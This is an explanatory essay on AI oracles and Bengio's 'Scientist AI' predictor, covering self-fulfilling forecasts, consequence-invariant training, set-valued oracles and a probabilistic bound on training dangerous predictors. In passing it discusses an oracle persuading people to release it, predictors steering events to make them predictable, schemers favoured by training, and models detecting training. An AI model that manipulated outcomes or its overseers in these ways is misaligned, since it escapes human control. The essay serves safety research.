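Showing an answer still affects the world. For example, drivers who all follow the same directions can jam a quiet street. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even an "oracle", an AI that can only answer questions, has this problem. A clever enough oracle might persuade people to release it.

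### Why tools might become agents

The writer Gwern replied to Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will prefer agents because they want results more than advice. Having a person check every decision is also slow. If the person accounts for half the time a trading program takes, improving the program can at most double the overall speed.

Gwern's more interesting argument is that acting makes a system better at finding things out. A program can answer hard questions better if it decides which parts of the input to study, how long to compute, what to look up and which experiment to run next. For example, researchers who check a trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the cases that a trial of fixed size needs. Gwern adds that an agent can always refrain from acting, so it should do at least as well as a tool once it has learned when acting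 is useless.

*Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for reaching a goal uses the available resources well, and that the most powerful resource may be the AI itself. An AI tool that honestly reports the best plan may therefore tell its owner to use it as an agent.

These arguments make it unlikely that a very capable machine could avoid choosing altogether. But a program that chooses what to read next to improve its answer need not favour any particular use of that answer. A more modest aim is a machine that chooses how to work out an answer but has no preference about what happens afterwards.

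### The ferry seller

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the fullest attempt at such a machine. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the nonprofit LawZero to build it and calls the design Scientist AI. Its core is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. It should be able to predict what agents will do, including when they will lie, without choosing its predictions to influence what happens.

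Suppose a man who sells ferry tickets tells most travellers that the bridge is closed. A language model trained to imitate him would repeat the claim. Bengio and colleagues would instead record that he *said* the bridge was closed. They reserve plain statements of fact for things like measurements, proofs and the results of running a program. Their predictor then treats the bridge being closed as one possible explanation of his remark, and his wish to sell tickets as another.

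Suppose the bridge is closed on 10% of days, and the seller says it is closed on 90% of days, whether or not it is. His claim is no evidence of a closure, so the probability stays at 10%. If a woman walking back from the bridge reports a closure on 80% of the days when there is one and on 5% of the others, her report raises the probability to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. The predictor can predict the seller's false claim without endorsing it, by giving a 90% chance that he will say "closed" tomorrow and a 10% chance that the bridge will be closed.

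Bengio and colleagues treat value judgements in the same way. They record "Red is the best colour" as something somebody said, so the predictor can learn what people value without taking a position. LawZero describes the design principle as separating understanding from preferences about how the world unfolds, which is close to Hume's view of reason. Someone who thinks that certain moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them could doubt that the separation will last. But in a system that only outputs probabilities, such a motive could affect the output only by distorting those probabilities.

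Bengio and colleagues have set out requirements for rewriting the training text but have not yet produced a finished program that does it. They also cannot be sure that the plain statements will keep their ordinary meaning. "The bridge is closed" might come to mean something like "most people would say the bridge is closed", and the predictor would then be imitating people after all. When a listener asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, named this kind of drift and said he could not completely rule it out. His team expects the statements to keep their ordinary meaning because it fits measurements, paraphrases, translations and denials all at once, and they suggest tests that compare the predictor's answers across these variations.

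### What happens if engineers score forecasts afterwards

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 10%, money and effort decline and the chance becomes 10%. If it announces 90%, the chance is 90%. An announcement of 80% would also come true, but only precariously.

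Engineers could wait for the outcome and then score the forecast by its surprise, the measure used in active inference. The average surprise is 0.33 for an announcement of 10% or 90%, and 0.50 for 80%. Training that rewards low surprise would favour announcing 10% or 90% over 80%, because those announcements make the outcome easier to predict, but it would not favour the startup's success over its failure.

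This is why Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, regard an oracle as an agent that acts by producing text and has an incentive to make the future predictable. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had already conceded, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, that a question-answering system can be viewed as an agent, and that a system maximising its long-term accuracy might do well by making the world more predictable.

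Changing the score helps only in simple cases. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that, for a question with two possible outcomes, a score can be chosen to keep a forecaster's departure from honesty as small as you like, but that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

Bengio and colleagues instead require training to be "consequence-invariant". Engineers train the predictor on a fixed record of the past, so its answers today can't change whether a startup in that record succeeded in 2015. They may not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of releasing its answers. This rules out releasing ten versions and keeping the one whose forecasts most often came true, because that would select partly for influence over events. Engineers may still add the outcomes to a larger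 record and use it for a later training run.

The predictor may still learn what its answers would cause. It can estimate the startup's chances if the oracle announces 90%, but training never makes the oracle more likely to announce 90% because doing so would help the startup succeed. So Genewein and colleagues' objection applies to an oracle that engineers grade on what happens after its answers. An oracle trained as Bengio proposes would still influence people, but its training would give it no direct incentive to do so.

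Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. Roughly, swapping two futures that were equally likely beforehand must not change how training treats a predictor. In their example, a value starts at 0 and moves up or down a line one step at a time. The chance of a step up is the probability the predictor outputs, as long as that is between 25% and 75%.

A predictor could steer the value toward 5 by announcing a 75% chance of a step up whenever the value is below 5 and a 25% chance whenever it is above. A predictor that treats up and down alike can't do this. If it announces a 75% chance of a step up at 3, it must announce a 75% chance of a step down at −3, which leads away from 5. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it can still pull the value back to 0 from both sides. That would also make the steps easier to predict, so the symmetry doesn't exclude every way of making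 the world more predictable, and the ban on rewarding consequences is still needed.

### Who picks among self-fulfilling answers?

Self-fulfilling predictions have been observed in an experiment. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes a study in which 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI predicted their choice. When the AI always predicted two boxes, people took two boxes more often, so its accuracy rose even though the program had not changed. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. Someone who saw only the results of the two-box version would think the AI had improved.

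One older proposal is to reward an oracle only when nobody reads its answer. Everitt and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I*, explain how this works for a system that predicts share prices. The operators randomly choose either to read an answer or to score it, never both, so whenever the system has an incentive to influence the market, it has no way to do so. Heitzig objects that such an oracle describes a world in which nobody reads its answer, while the founder wants to know her chances now that she and her investors have read it.

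Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate code, which must follow explicit criteria that people can inspect. It might announce whichever of 10%, 80% and 90% would lead to the least harm, according to the predictor. Sometimes any forecast would be wrong once announced. Suppose a navigation app diverts drivers from a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam there is at least 50%. The real chance is 20% if the app diverts them and 80% if it doesn't. The code could announce 50%, the forecast with the smallest error, but that would still be wrong by 30 percentage points.

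Heitzig worries that a capable system could exploit any rule for picking one number, and proposes that the oracle report a range instead. The oracle first estimates what would happen if it gave no answer. It then adds what would happen if people heard that estimate, and continues until nothing a reader could take from the range would lead to a result outside the range.

If the startup's chance is 30% without an answer, and each announcement would scare off a few more investors until the chance settled at 10%, the oracle reports 10% to 30%. This range leaves out 90%, which would also have come true if announced. Heitzig therefore offers a version that includes every self-fulfilling number, which here would give 10% to 90%.

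The oracle then has nothing to pick, but the designers have to choose between the two versions, and the founder has to decide what to do with the range. She could at least learn from a range of 10% to 90% that the outcome depends heavily on what people believe.

### Is accuracy itself a goal?

A predictor can be trained for accuracy without having accuracy as a goal, because a finished system need not pursue the measure that engineers used to train it, as with the program that learned to pull the left lever. A weather forecaster who cared only about being right might forecast rain and then seed the clouds, whereas one whose estimates had merely been shaped by accuracy would just give the forecast.

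Training alone doesn't show which kind of system has resulted. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) lists several things that a language model trained to predict text might turn out to be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world, an agent that minimises its prediction error, and an agent that maximises its accuracy over the long run. An agent seeking long-run accuracy might predict the training text as well as a model of the world would, and behave differently only when it could make the future more predictable. *Conditioning Predictive Models* still argues that there is more reason for hope in training for prediction than for other aims, because prediction is such a simple objective.

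Part of Bengio's design does make choices to improve accuracy. A component called the Explainer picks which possible explanations to consider, such as the ferry seller's wish to sell tickets, and the predictor can average over them. If a learned component also chooses what to search for, Bengio and colleagues say a search should count as successful only if it improves the predictor's fit to the fixed training target. Gwern is therefore right that the machine has to choose. This component's goal can be described as a better estimate, much as a chess program's goal is a win, but the goal concerns only the current question. A component that tried to be right about next year's questions could have a reason to seek more computing power or change the world.

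The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Under Zachary Kenton and colleagues' test, a system counts as an agent when it would act differently if its actions had different effects. The predictor and the code that looks for a self-fulfilling number pass this test together, because they would announce a different number if the investors reacted differently. The combined system therefore counts as an agent that aims to announce numbers that come true, even if the predictor inside it has no such aim.

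### Could goals arise by accident?

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, objects that engineers can't get a docile tool just by wanting one, because AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. Bengio first replies that such driven systems are rare. In his 2025 talk, he treated agency as a matter of degree, measured by how reliably a system reaches a goal despite chance and opposition. If only one move in a hundred is good enough at each of 100 turns in a game of Go, a player who moves at random has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of finding a winning sequence. Specifying that sequence takes about 664 bits, which Bengio uses as a score for agency.

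The 2026 paper applies this idea to dangerous predictors. A predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers, even after a safety check, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set limit. Bengio and colleagues prove that

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how far they are from the ideal one. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in a group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

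For *R* to be small, the harm must require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose replies the predictor checks for safety. Seriously harming 100 users might require the predictor to approve 100 bad replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. The paper presents this as an illustration and doesn't assume independence. The fraction could be far higher if the mistakes share a cause, since a single misconception, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could produce most of them at once.

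*C* matters at least as much. Winning strategies at Go are extremely rare among random ones, yet developers have trained programs that find them, because the training algorithm uses wins as a signal of what to favour. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* should be small for their predictor because consequence-invariant training contains no such signal for harm. Training could still favour schemers by accident. Predicting schemers well, for instance, may require working out good schemes, in which case training will favour that ability. A predictor can have the ability without scheming, but the ability might make schemers more common among accurate predictors than among random ones.

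The proof is a few lines of algebra. It assumes that some finite *C* exists, and if *C* is too large, the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. Bengio and colleagues say neither *C* nor *R* can be calculated directly in practice. They suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it.

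Nobody has yet reported an experiment on the full design. The one experiment that LawZero describes on its research page tested ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity during one sentence and then asked the model which sentence it was. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers discuss whether a model might similarly detect that it is in training. This matters for safety tests but provides little evidence about whether a predictor can lack goals.

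The bound also covers only hidden goals in a single predictor. It leaves out people who misuse an honest predictor, isolated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and interactions between several predictors. It measures danger by what the training data support, so even a perfect predictor may underestimate a hazard if the data contain too little about it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

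### Where the goals go

The predictor gives probabilities, and separate code decides what to release or do. Before releasing an answer, the code uses the predictor to estimate the chance of a specified harm with and without the release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by at least a set factor. For example, raising the chance of harm from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds.

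Somebody has to specify the harm and choose that factor. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a human decision about values, and Bengio said in his 2025 talk that he hoped people would make it democratically. Withholding an answer can also be unsafe, for example when a doctor asks whether a patient is having a heart attack. Small risks can add up too. If the effects multiplied, 100 answers that each raised the odds of harm by 5% would together raise them about 130-fold. The designers therefore also have to limit the total risk and show that the rule for single answers keeps the system within that limit.

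Bengio has become more interested in building agents from the predictor. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, he said he had focused heavily on predictors without agency and could have explained his work better, since the world is demanding agents. In the short term, he wants to use the predictor to check the actions of other companies' agents. He then wants to make it the core of an agent by having it estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He believes similar mathematics can show that such an agent is safe, but the July paper leaves that for later work.

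Turning the predictor into an agent takes very little extra code. The added code only needs to pick the action that gives the founder's startup the best predicted chance of success. As with the endgame table, a rival could use the same predictions to make the startup fail.
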